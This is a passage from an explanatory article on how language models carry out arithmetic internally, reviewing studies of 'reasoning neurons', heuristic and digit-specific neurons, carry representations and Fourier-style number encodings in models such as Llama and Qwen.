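The result for random neurons is also surprising, because adding noise to just 0.03% or so of the model's neurons made it lose a third of its correct answers. Rai and Yao suggest that some of these neurons matter for other reasons, such as understanding the context. It seems more likely that much of the damage came from the noise itself, which adds something new to the residual stream as well as obscuring what was there.

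The same search found 112 neurons, 54 of them for connectors, in Llama 3 8B, a newer model. But this model was far more sensitive, and adding a little noise to only 10 or 20 random neurons cut its accuracy from 45.23% to less than 2%. Rai and Yao think the noise pushed the model's activations outside their normal range. Since disturbing a few random neurons does this much damage, the test can't show whether the neurons found by the search are especially important.

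Zeroing units instead of adding noise has the same problem, because a model may need a few units for everything it does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set five units of Llama 3 8B Instruct to zero, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.88 to about 1.5 million. Their search covered units in many parts of the model, not only neurons in the sense used here. A model in that state would also fail GSM8K, but that failure would not show that arithmetic reasoning is located in those five units. Rai and Yao did not measure what other abilities their neurons support, so their result does not show whether those neurons are specific to arithmetic reasoning. They also did not test reproducibility by repeating the search on new problems.

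### Activity without right answers

In one of the eight worked examples, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The solution finds how many are left by adding 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracting 35 to get 39.

Rai and Yao altered the worked examples in several ways to see how accuracy and neuron activity changed. In one version they replaced the results with wrong numbers, so that 32 + 42 = 12 and 12 − 35 = 45. In another they replaced the results with people's names, so that 32 + 42 = Cedric and Cedric − 35 = Hendricks. They counted how often a reasoning neuron was among the ten most active in its layer as the model read each prompt.

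| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K | Activations of reasoning neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.83% | 1,119 |
| Wrong numbers as results | 16.45% | 1,139 |
| No explanatory text | 13.41% | 783 |
| Addition only | 13.26% | 1,350 |
| Multiplication only | 13.13% | 1,051 |
| No equations | 12.58% | 842 |
| Names as results | 7.58% | 1,087 |

With names as results, accuracy fell by more than half, but the neurons were almost as active as before. The model's own solutions explain why. Given a problem about a woman who eats 3 of her 16 eggs, it wrote that 16 − 3 = Dylan, and it eventually gave "Dylan" as the answer. It had chosen the right operation for that step and then copied the odd format. The neurons' activity may therefore reflect some real reasoning, but it does not show whether the reasoning works. Rai and Yao conclude that activating these neurons is necessary for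 reasoning but not sufficient. (This is a different claim from the sufficiency test described earlier, which would keep only the 113 neurons and ablate the others. They did not try that.)

The other rows also weaken the evidence that activity is linked to success. The neurons were as active for 32 + 42 = 12 as for 32 + 42 = 74, so they seem to respond to text that looks like a sum, whether or not it is correct. The addition-only prompt produced the most activations but lower accuracy than the standard prompt. Even the multiplication neurons were more active on it, with 173 activations against 98 on the standard prompt. Its examples are longer, which gives every neuron more chances to be active and makes the raw counts hard to interpret.

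Rai and Yao looked for a better explanation by comparing all the neurons active at the positions where they had changed the results. The standard prompt shared 63% of these neurons with the wrong-number prompt and only 15% with the names prompt, which matches the difference in accuracy. But one would expect this gap in overlap anyway, because a model processes "12" more like "74" than like "Cedric".

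The best evidence that the reasoning neurons track reasoning comes from a test whose prompts contained no worked examples. The researchers tried four general instructions, such as "Break this down", which gave accuracies from 4.47% to 11.06%. Instructions with higher accuracy tended to produce higher average activations in these neurons while the model wrote its solution. Accuracy had no such relationship with the number of reasoning words in the solutions, so the neurons may carry some information that the words do not. With only four instructions, though, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

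Rai and Yao acknowledge that this activity can be "faked" by getting a model to write a string of reasoning words without solving anything. The features that sparse autoencoders find have the same weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of candidate reasoning features.

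Llama 2's weakness at arithmetic reasoning also made the search harder. At an accuracy of about 17%, it would solve three or four of the 20 problems used to collect the neurons, so most of the activity probably came from failed attempts. Recent models of a similar or smaller size are much better at these problems. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 88% on GSM8K for Qwen3 1.7B and 93% for Qwen3 4B. A stronger model would give more examples of successful reasoning, but the words associated with reasoning would still be less distinctive than those associated with toxicity.

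### What the chocolate problem requires

A solver has to do six things to get 39 from the chocolate problem, and few of them have a word marking them.

- Read the quantities. The numerals are in the text, but numerals also appear in dates and phone numbers. The problem says only that the sister "had 42", so the solver has to infer that these are chocolates too.
- Choose the operations. "Ate" suggests subtraction, although it is not an arithmetic word. The only hint of addition is "in total", and that phrase comes in the question about how many are left. Someone who took it as an instruction to add everything would get 109.
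- Put the operations in order. No word marks this, and more than one order works. The solver can calculate (32 + 42) − 35, or imagine that all 35 came from the sister's share and calculate 32 + (42 − 35). Both give 39.
- Calculate 32 + 42. If the model writes the sum out, "+" and "=" mark it. The result, 74, is specific to these numbers.
- Carry 74 forward. The model may write "74" again in the next line, but no word marks the act of fetching it.
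- Calculate 74 − 35. The minus sign marks the operation, and the result is again specific to the problem.

Rai and Yao's seed tokens cover the written sums and the words that introduce each line, but barely cover the reasoning that decides which sums to do.

Teachers see this difficulty when some pupils learn keywords for each operation, such as "more" for addition. In Education Week's *Why Word Problems Are Such a Struggle for Students* (2023), the education researcher Sarah Powell says that "there is no single word that means an operation". Powell and colleagues checked more than 200 problems from American school tests. According to the article, keywords led to the right operation in less than half of the single-step problems and less than 10% of the multi-step ones. Keywords work much better for toxicity, where ten words could nearly replace a trained probe.

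### Limits of the search

Some of the difficulty comes from the tools and could shrink with better ones.

Vocabulary projection can only find neurons whose role shows in the words they promote. A neuron that promotes "left", "remaining" and "leftover" could be very useful for the chocolate problem, but it would fail the subtraction filter because none of those words is on the seed list. A neuron that helped to produce 74 by promoting a range of numbers would fail as well. The model may therefore have more neurons that matter for subtraction than the two that were found.

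Converting a model's internal state into vocabulary can miss even plain numbers. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX 20B, an older model, sums such as 143 + 81. They converted its residual stream into vocabulary at each layer and checked whether either of the two numbers was ever the top token. The first number was in 49% of the sums and the second in 45%, and in 64% one appeared without the other. The model is good at such sums and cannot solve them from one number, so the missing number must have been present in a form the method missed. It may have ranked just below the top or had no direct counterpart in the vocabulary.

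However, when a problem calls for an operation, the model's scores for words that name the operation can rise. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on short problems in which "buys" implied addition and "eats" implied subtraction. When a problem called for addition, the scores of words such as "add" and "plus", which did not appear in the problem, began to rise around layers 13 and 14 at the problem's last token. A keyword search could find neurons that contribute to that rise, but it would have more trouble with the order of several operations, because there is no obvious token for it.

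Searching only among the most active neurons can also miss neurons that matter for mathematical reasoning. In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared good and bad solutions to the same competition problems from the MATH dataset and selected neurons that were relatively more active in the good ones. In the middle layers, many of these were not among the most active neurons. Raising the selected neurons' activations by 10% increased the MATH score of Llama 3.2 3B from 47.7% to 50.1%, while doing the same to an equal number of the most active neurons lowered it slightly, to 47.3%.

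Rai and Yao's search also misses large negative activations, since it ranks neurons from the highest value down. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, keep only neurons whose average activation is positive for correct solutions and negative for incorrect ones, or the reverse. In the toxicity experiments, neurons with negative activations accounted for much of the effect of training, so a search for reasoning that leaves them out could miss important neurons.

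Scoring is harder too. A toxicity scorer rates the model's 10 or 20 tokens directly, but the usual score for a word problem depends only on the final number. If a damaged model writes 32 + 42 = 76 and then 76 − 35 = 41, it gets no credit, although it chose both operations correctly and its only mistake was in the addition. A model can also reach the right number through faulty steps, so Tang and colleagues had to read their solutions and remove those that did. Because the final number is an incomplete measure of the reasoning, anyone measuring a neuron's importance also has to decide which of the many tokens in a long solution should count.

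It is also unclear what text without reasoning should look like. To isolate toxicity, Duan and colleagues could compare toxic and harmless versions of the same sentences. For the chocolate problem, each possible comparison isolates something different:

- A bare answer of "39" removes the written steps, but the model may still have worked through the problem internally.
- A story about the chocolates with no question removes the need to reason, but it also removes the equations and most of the words that go with them.
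- A wrong solution keeps the topic and the style, but it still contains reasoning. A neuron that is equally active in right and wrong solutions, perhaps because every solution needs it, will show no difference.

Researchers can still build good pairs of problems for a single part of the task, such as choosing the operation. Cheng's "buys" and "eats" problems kept the same numbers and changed the operation. Replacing "ate" with "bought" in the chocolate problem would also change the operation but not the numbers, and the answer would become 109.

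Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied the whole plan of operations in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. They could not train a probe for the plan because several formulas can be equally correct, as with the two ways of reaching 39, and nobody knows which one the model is using. So they compared pairs of problems that differed by one operation. For example, one version of the chocolate problem might add that Leah then gives 4 away, while the other would add an equally long remark about the box.

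They gave the model the longer problem with a written solution that left out the extra step. At the last token of that solution, they replaced the model's state at one layer with its state from the shorter problem. If the replacement carried the shorter plan, the model should treat the solution as complete and move on to its answer. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full switch to the shorter problem's behaviour), the effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. By using a well-designed pair of problems, they were thus able to locate something that has no keyword or label, though only in a band of layers and not in particular neurons.

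### Facts about the model

Better tools would not remove the rest of the difficulty, which comes from the way models solve these problems.

Arithmetic reasoning uses several skills, and models seem to carry them out in different places. In Llama 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues found that the operation emerged around layers 13 and 14, the numbers reached the last token around layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward layers had their largest effect on the result at layer 18. They could also change the operation without changing the numbers. When they copied the model's state from a problem of the form x − y into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model's answer shifted from 8 towards 2, which is 5 − 3.

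The skills respond differently to chain of thought as well. Across four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, writing out the steps raised accuracy on bare calculations by 58.7 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy at translating a problem into symbols by only 6.7 points. A single set of "reasoning neurons" would therefore have to include separate groups for different skills, and an experimenter could not tell from a GSM8K score which group they had damaged.

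Arithmetic reasoning also depends on relations between quantities. Toxicity is a property of a piece of text, so a model can represent it by moving the residual stream in one direction. In the chocolate problem, by contrast, the role of 35 depends on who did what with the chocolates. If Leah had 35 and the sisters ate 32, the problem would contain the same words and numbers, but the answer would be 45. Counting arithmetic words would not distinguish the two versions, so the model has to connect each number with its role.

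Neurons cannot make those connections alone, since only attention heads can bring the numbers together and fetch 74 when the model needs it for the next sum. Qu and Gomes found evidence that heads are also important for choosing the operations. They ablated 297 heads in layers 23 to 36 of Llama 3.3, selected by how strongly they responded to irrelevant remarks in a problem. The model then solved only 2% of the problems it had previously got right, compared with 98% after they ablated 297 random heads from other layers.

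Two annotators read 60 failed solutions from each condition without knowing which heads had been removed. A correct reading of the problem followed by wrong or missing operations accounted for 91% of the failures with the selected heads removed, compared with 10% with random heads removed. The random heads came from outside the band, so removing any 297 heads inside it might do similar damage. Still, the type of failure suggests that the selected heads play a role in planning, and a search restricted to neurons would not find them.

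Finally, the neurons that a model uses to understand "ate" or "sister" will also look necessary for the chocolate problem. An experimenter could check for this by asking the damaged model how many chocolates the sister had, which requires reading but no calculation. But if the same neurons serve both reading and arithmetic, no search could separate the two abilities, and arithmetic reasoning would fail the specificity test at the level of neurons.

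The two sums are much easier to isolate than the rest of the problem. A researcher can generate thousands of matched pairs, such as 32 + 42 and 32 + 43, and use a program to check the answers, which are only a token or two long. Researchers can therefore see what a single neuron contributes to arithmetic most clearly by testing bare sums.

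## What does a single neuron contribute to a calculation?

Researchers working on bare sums first studied whole layers and later single neurons. In the early work, they found that attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position of the prompt, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the result.

### From layers to neurons

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced how information about numbers moves through GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They asked it questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?", replaced one layer's output with its output for a question with different numbers, and measured how the probabilities of the two questions' answers changed. The replacements had large effects in three places: the first feed-forward layer at the numbers,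 and attention layers 11 to 18 and the feed-forward layers around layer 20 at the last token.

They then chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, so that a patch changed the numbers but not the result. The attention layers mattered about as much as before, but the later feed-forward layers' share of the total feed-forward effect at the last token fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. So attention seems to carry the numbers, and these feed-forward layers seem to supply the result. Baeumel and colleagues, who decoded sums such as 143 + 81 layer by layer, found this division in models that are good at arithmetic but not in models that are poor at it.

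Stolfo and colleagues also looked for the most important units in layer 19. The top 400 for sums written in digits shared half their members with the top 400 for sums written in words, but only 22% with the top 400 for repeating a number from the question. The overlap with factual questions was no greater than chance. This is some evidence that the units are specific to arithmetic, but they were the 4,096 entries of the layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here. The choice of unit can matter a great deal. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

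In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied individual heads and neurons in the original Llama 7B. They disabled each of its 1,024 attention heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 problems each time. Disabling a head lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points in 976 cases and by more than ten in only three. Some heads were specialised. Disabling one in layer 17 lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, and disabling one in layer 14 lowered accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8%.

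They described four stages for a sum such as 3 + 5. First, early neurons strengthen the features of "3" and "5". Early attention layers then transform those features and carry them to the last position. Next, the head in layer 17 activates late neurons that promote the answer. Finally, some of those neurons activate others in later layers. One late neuron promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French, German and Italian words for eight. Disabling the head reduced that neuron's activation on this sum from 6.21 to 0.95.

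For each one-digit addition and subtraction, Yu and Ananiadou then selected the 99 neurons that seemed most important, based on how much each neuron promoted the model's answer. Ablating those 99 reduced accuracy by 100%, whereas ablating all the other neurons from layer 17 onwards reduced it by only 3.9%. But the 99 neurons can differ from one problem to the next, because a neuron that promotes "eight" does not help with 3 + 4.

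A model could handle one-digit sums with a memorised table, as Yu and Ananiadou think Llama does. A table for two numbers between 0 and 300 would need about 90,000 entries for each operation.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested how Llama 3 8B and three other models handle these larger numbers, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =" across all four basic operations. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step.

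To find the circuit, the researchers replaced the activation of each attention head and feed-forward layer with its activation from a randomly chosen arithmetic problem, using 100 correctly answered prompts per operation. Addition, subtraction and division needed only six heads each, and multiplication needed 20. Together with the feed-forward layers, these heads scored an average of 0.96 on sufficiency across the four operations. Three of the heads do the same job for every operation. One copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator and the third copies the second number.

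That score depends on the right answer's logit as a fraction of the highest logit, so unlike accuracy, it can be high even when the circuit gives a wrong number a slightly higher logit than the right one.

A probe could read the right answer reliably only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, so the team patched each neuron there separately to find the most important ones. When they kept the top 200 in each layer (about 1.5%), or 3,200 for each operation, and replaced the others with their averages, the sufficiency score was high. The sets for any two operations overlapped considerably, with an average Jaccard index of 54%.

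To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many of the plots showed clear stripes, bands or grids. The researchers sorted these patterns into five types of rule, which they call heuristics:

- Range: one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder: one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5.
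- Digit pattern: one of the numbers, or the result, has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- Identical numbers: the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron promotes "0".
- Several results: the neuron promotes a few unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. The team used this type only for division.

Neurons that respond to the result usually promote matching numbers. One in layer 31 has the ten numbers from 250 to 259 as its top number tokens, and one in layer 29 promotes 192, 384, 288 and other multiples of 8. Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers in the problem often have top tokens with no obvious connection to the answer. These neurons seem to prepare information for later layers.

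An automatic procedure assigned at least one of these rules to 91% of the 3,200 neurons. For each rule, it counted the sums that fit the rule, took the same number of sums that activated the neuron most strongly, and accepted the match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. This test is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. A neuron with no pattern would overlap by about 10% with a rule that covers a tenth of all sums, but by about 50% with "the first number is even", which covers half of them. The 91% therefore probably includes some neurons that follow their rule only loosely.

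Arora and colleagues found some of the same patterns with a different method. They gave Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. For every last digit, at least one neuron's contribution distinguished sums ending in that digit from the rest. The best neuron did this for sums ending in 1. Ranking sums by its contribution placed a sum ending in 1 above one with a different last digit 99.9% of the time. An automatic description of this neuron, based on its behaviour in ordinary text, mentioned only the word "and" before lists, so searching such descriptions for arithmetic neurons would have missed it.

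Arora and colleagues also found a neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, but almost none for other remainders, such as those after division by 3 or 7. The tens-digit neurons were noisier and may instead track the approximate size of the sum. Nikankin's remainder rules included divisors up to 15, so some neurons may have been given those labels only because the threshold was loose. However, the two studies used different ranges of numbers, and Arora and colleagues tested only addition.

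### One subtraction, step by step

When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron in the first layer is active at 68 because that number ends in 8. Attention can carry that information to the last position, where a neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues found both neurons.

Suppose there are two more late neurons, one for results between 130 and 160 and one for results ending in 8. Suppose also that each of the three adds 1 to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule.

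| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Between 130 and 160 | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 153 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, but no neuron identifies it alone. Removing any one of the neurons would leave 158 tied with other candidates.

The neuron for results from 150 to 180 has to respond to the result before the model outputs it. A gated neuron, like those in Llama, could do this with two comparisons. If the residual stream contains the sizes of the two numbers, a and b, the neuron's activation could be f(a − b − 150) × (180 − (a − b)), where f turns negative values into zero. For 226 − 68, the activation is 8 × 22 = 176. For 200 − 100, the first factor is zero, so the neuron adds nothing. For 250 − 50, the activation is 50 × (−20) = −1,000, so the neuron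 lowers the scores of the numbers it normally promotes. Nobody has extracted this exact formula from a model, but it shows that a neuron can detect a range of results using only weighted sums and one multiplication.

The last digit is harder to detect because it repeats every ten numbers. Some researchers describe such repeating patterns as waves, or Fourier features.

### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules one at a time by setting all of a rule's neurons to zero and giving the model 100 sums that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95% on the sums that fit, and by less on the others. The model still answered most of the matching sums correctly, partly because other rules also support each answer and partly because many neurons miss some of the sums that fit their rule.

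In a second test, they identified the rules that fit a particular sum and ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons that matched rules that did not fit. This is a stricter comparison than one with random neurons, because the control neurons were also important for arithmetic. In Pythia 6.9B, an older open model, ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

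Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because each rule adds its support separately, in no fixed order, and the total determines the answer. They contrast it with a general procedure such as column subtraction, which would work for any numbers, and with a memorised list of sums.

The wrong answers also fit this account. When the researchers compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had, on average, more neurons whose rules covered the sum, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the right answer's logit.

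The team tested whether the model first learns some other method, which the rules later replace, by examining saved versions of Pythia 6.9B, starting with the earliest that was good at arithmetic. The final rules appeared gradually. In the earlier versions, neurons that already followed their final rules accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rule neurons contributed, and ablating the matching neurons was already enough to ruin accuracy.

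Different sums fit different rules, so the important neurons should change from one sum to the next. This may be one reason why, in Li and Subramani's six tasks, only a small share of a typical example's important neurons recurred across examples.

### Digit by digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Modular Arithmetic* that separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of an answer. They first looked for neurons whose activation depended on the digits in one position. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units place, so a units neuron should respond similarly to all three. They scored every neuron by how well its activation distinguished sums with different digits in a given position, and kept those that scored above a threshold.

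The researchers then patched one group of neurons at a time. Llama 3 8B correctly answers 347 + 231 with 578. When they replaced the activations of its units-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773, the answer became 573. It kept the original hundreds and tens digits but took the units digit from 773.

The table shows how often a patch changed the answer exactly as intended, across 200 pairs of problems per operation, using the threshold that worked best for each group.

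| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These changes are surprisingly specific, since each answer is a single token and the output format doesn't require the model to treat its digits separately. The separation is not complete, though. Patching the units neurons for addition in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the intended answer by 31 percentage points, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the tens and the units replaced. In the 70B model, most patches did not produce the intended answer.

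The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer belonged to one of the digit groups for addition. Each group is specific in the sense that patching it changes one digit and leaves the others alone, even though it contains many neurons.

The result was different for Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, 70% to 90% of the neurons in its later layers depended on the hundreds part of the sum, and none passed the threshold for depending on the units digit. The model can leave the units digit for a later step, so the groups of neurons seem to depend on what it has to write next.

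The main tests used only sums without carrying. To test a carry, Baeumel and colleagues reused the sum 347 + 231 and patched in the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. If those neurons also handled the carry, the answer should have become 582. The answer that gained most was 572, which has the new units digit but no carry. The carry probably comes from another part of the model.

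Wen, Zhu and colleagues (*The Shape of Addition*, 2026) looked for carries in the residual stream of Qwen3 4B while it added three ten-digit numbers. Their results suggest that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. If the next two columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. A small error wouldn't change that carry, but at 0.98 it could turn a carry of 0 into 1. Most of the model's mistakes were off by one, and they clustered near whole numbers, where the carry changes.

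Other models may handle carries differently. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the position of each space to represent the incoming carry explicitly. Such a model can therefore learn to carry if its training data is formatted suitably, even if large general-purpose models do not seem to follow the school method.

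### Rules and digits together

The two accounts agree more than their titles suggest. Baeumel and colleagues examined the highest-scoring neurons in each digit group and found many of Nikankin's rules among them. A neuron in the units group responded to even results, which can be identified by their last digit, and one in the hundreds group responded to results from 900 to 999, which all start with 9. They suggest that many of the rules are parts of the digit groups, but they examined only a small sample and judged the patterns by eye.

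Some of Nikankin's neurons fit less well into three groups because they depend on more than one digit. The one that promotes 250 to 259 depends on the hundreds and the tens, because it promotes 150 to 159 less strongly. Another promotes 163, 263, 363 and 464, among others, so it depends on the tens and the units. If many neurons combine digits like this, they could not be divided perfectly into three groups, which may be one reason the patches often failed.

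The estimates of 1.5% and 60% of neurons differ partly because the studies selected neurons differently. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, while Baeumel and colleagues selected those whose activations vary with a digit. A neuron's activation can vary with the units digit even if the neuron contributes almost nothing to the answer. The 1.5% figure is therefore a better guide to how many neurons the model needs, while the 60% figure shows how widely information about digits is spread through a layer.

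### Symbols, words and code

If these neurons do arithmetic in general, they should be important however the calculation is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models, using the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and short word problems. Each word problem needed only one operation, so these problems tested calculation more than arithmetic reasoning.

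Llama 3 8B solved 96.9% of the multiplications when they were written in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in words. But in all three formats, a probe could first decode most answers at layer 19, which suggests that the calculation happens at a similar stage.

The researchers searched for important neurons in each format separately, using 100 correctly answered prompts per operation. They ranked the neurons in each layer with a fast estimate, then checked the top 2,000 by patching them one at a time. The overlap between the three lists, measured by the Jaccard index, was highest when they kept about 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined when they kept more. The most important neurons were therefore more likely to be shared across formats than those ranked lower. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the researchers compared the rules of 784 shared neurons, or about 49 in each of the 16 layers searched.

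Ablating the shared neurons quickly reduced the right answer's relative logit, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in those layers, scores on addition and subtraction came close to the full model's with about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Scores on multiplication and division recovered more gradually. All the attention heads and earlier layers remained intact, so the shared neurons are sufficient only for the late feed-forward part of the calculation. They may also do things unrelated to arithmetic, since the researchers did not test other abilities.

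The researchers next took arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one, at the last token only. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

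Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits for each format. That is plausible, but the test does not show where the failure began. The copied activations already depend on the output of earlier layers, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, so the patch could correct the answer even if the error began when those layers processed the word problem.

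The shared neurons also had similar rules across formats. In Llama 3 8B, 53.9% of those with a rule for addition had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For multiplication, 20.1% did, compared with about 2% by chance. Most of the other neurons kept some of their rule types and changed others. Overall, the evidence favours a common core of arithmetic neurons whose behaviour depends somewhat on the format.

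### What a neuron cannot do

An expression such as 3 + (6 − 2) needs two operations, so the model may have to compute 4 before 7. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory or Reasoning?*, looked for such intermediate results, mainly in the 48-layer Qwen2.5 14B. They copied the model's state at one layer from a run on this expression into a run on 0 + (0 − 0) and checked whether the output changed to 4 or 7.

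The intermediate and final results both began to appear around layer 31, at the last token of the expression. In one group of expressions, the intermediate result then faded as the final result became easier to recover, which suggests that the later layers used the intermediate result to produce the final one. Other groups followed different patterns, so the model does not seem to work through every expression in the same order. The important attention heads also varied with the operations in the expression. A circuit with the most important 1% of connections between components recovered 85% of the model's performance on average.

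Li and colleagues found the 4 in the model's whole state at one position, after several layers had contributed to it. It would be much harder for a single neuron to produce such a result, because it always adds the same value vector. The simplified neuron for results between 150 and 180 has an activation of 176 on 226 − 68 = 158 and 200 on 230 − 60 = 170, but it promotes the same numbers in both cases. A higher activation would raise the scores of all those numbers without changing their order. The neuron can detect that a result lies in its range, but to subtract, it would have to promote a different number for each result.

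## How can 28 neurons add two numbers?

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced much of Llama 3.1 8B's addition to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18. A single neuron cannot write 22 for one sum and 23 for the next, but two neurons together can if the model stores numbers as positions on circles. The 28 neurons appear to work this way.

### Numbers as positions on circles

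A pointer on a circle with ten marks can store the last digit of any number. The pointer starts at 0 and moves one mark for each unit, so counting to 22 takes it round twice and leaves it on the mark for 2. A circle with two marks stores whether a number is odd or even. A circle with T marks has period T, and the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T. With period 10, the numbers 2, 12, 22 and 32 are all at 72°.

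A model can store the pointer's position as horizontal and vertical coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, so each circle needs two directions in the residual stream. Researchers call these coordinates Fourier features, after Joseph Fourier, the mathematician who built complicated curves out of simple waves.

On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. With period 10, the number 8 is at 288° and 4 is at 144°. Together they make 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2. This gives the last digit of 12 but not the ten, so a circle with a longer period has to supply the rest. With period 100, every number from 0 to 99 has its own position, but neighbours are easy to confuse because they are only 3.6° apart, compared with 180° for period 2.

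The idea came from a much simpler network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112 and 100 + 20 gives 7. The network learned to place each number on several circles, five of which mattered. It combined the two numbers' angles, α and β, using the school formula cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. It then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the sum's angle, which is highest when the gap is zero. A wrong answer can score well on one circle, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that low scores on the other circles cancel this out. Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than chance without the frequencies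 of the five important circles, and slightly better than before when they removed the other 95% of frequencies instead.

Ordinary addition, unlike addition modulo 113, does not wrap around. Even so, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of periodic features in GPT-2 XL after further training on sums of numbers up to 260. Features with long periods gave the rough size of the answer, and those with short periods gave its exact last digit. Removing the long-period features from the feed-forward layers' output cut accuracy from 99.7% to 35.9%, and the wrong answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short-period features from the attention layers' output cut accuracy to 78.4% and produced errors smaller than 6, so the exact digit depended mostly on attention in this model.

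Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had been given no extra training. They modelled the numbers from 0 to 99 as points on a helix, which combines circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for size. In GPT-J, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 seemed to build the sum's position on the helix, and layers 19 to 27 seemed to turn that position into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the positions of the two numbers into the position of their sum. The sum's position also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the other two models.

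A model could also keep a separate circle for each digit. Levy and Geva trained probes to read those circles in Llama 3 8B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2025), and recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time. A probe for a single circle with 2,000 marks almost never recovered the number. They also tried to change a digit by moving its pointer halfway round the circle. Moving the tens pointer in "375 + 0 =", for example, should change the answer to 325. This produced the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, though about half came close. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model may also store the number in some other form.

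### Why waves are not enough

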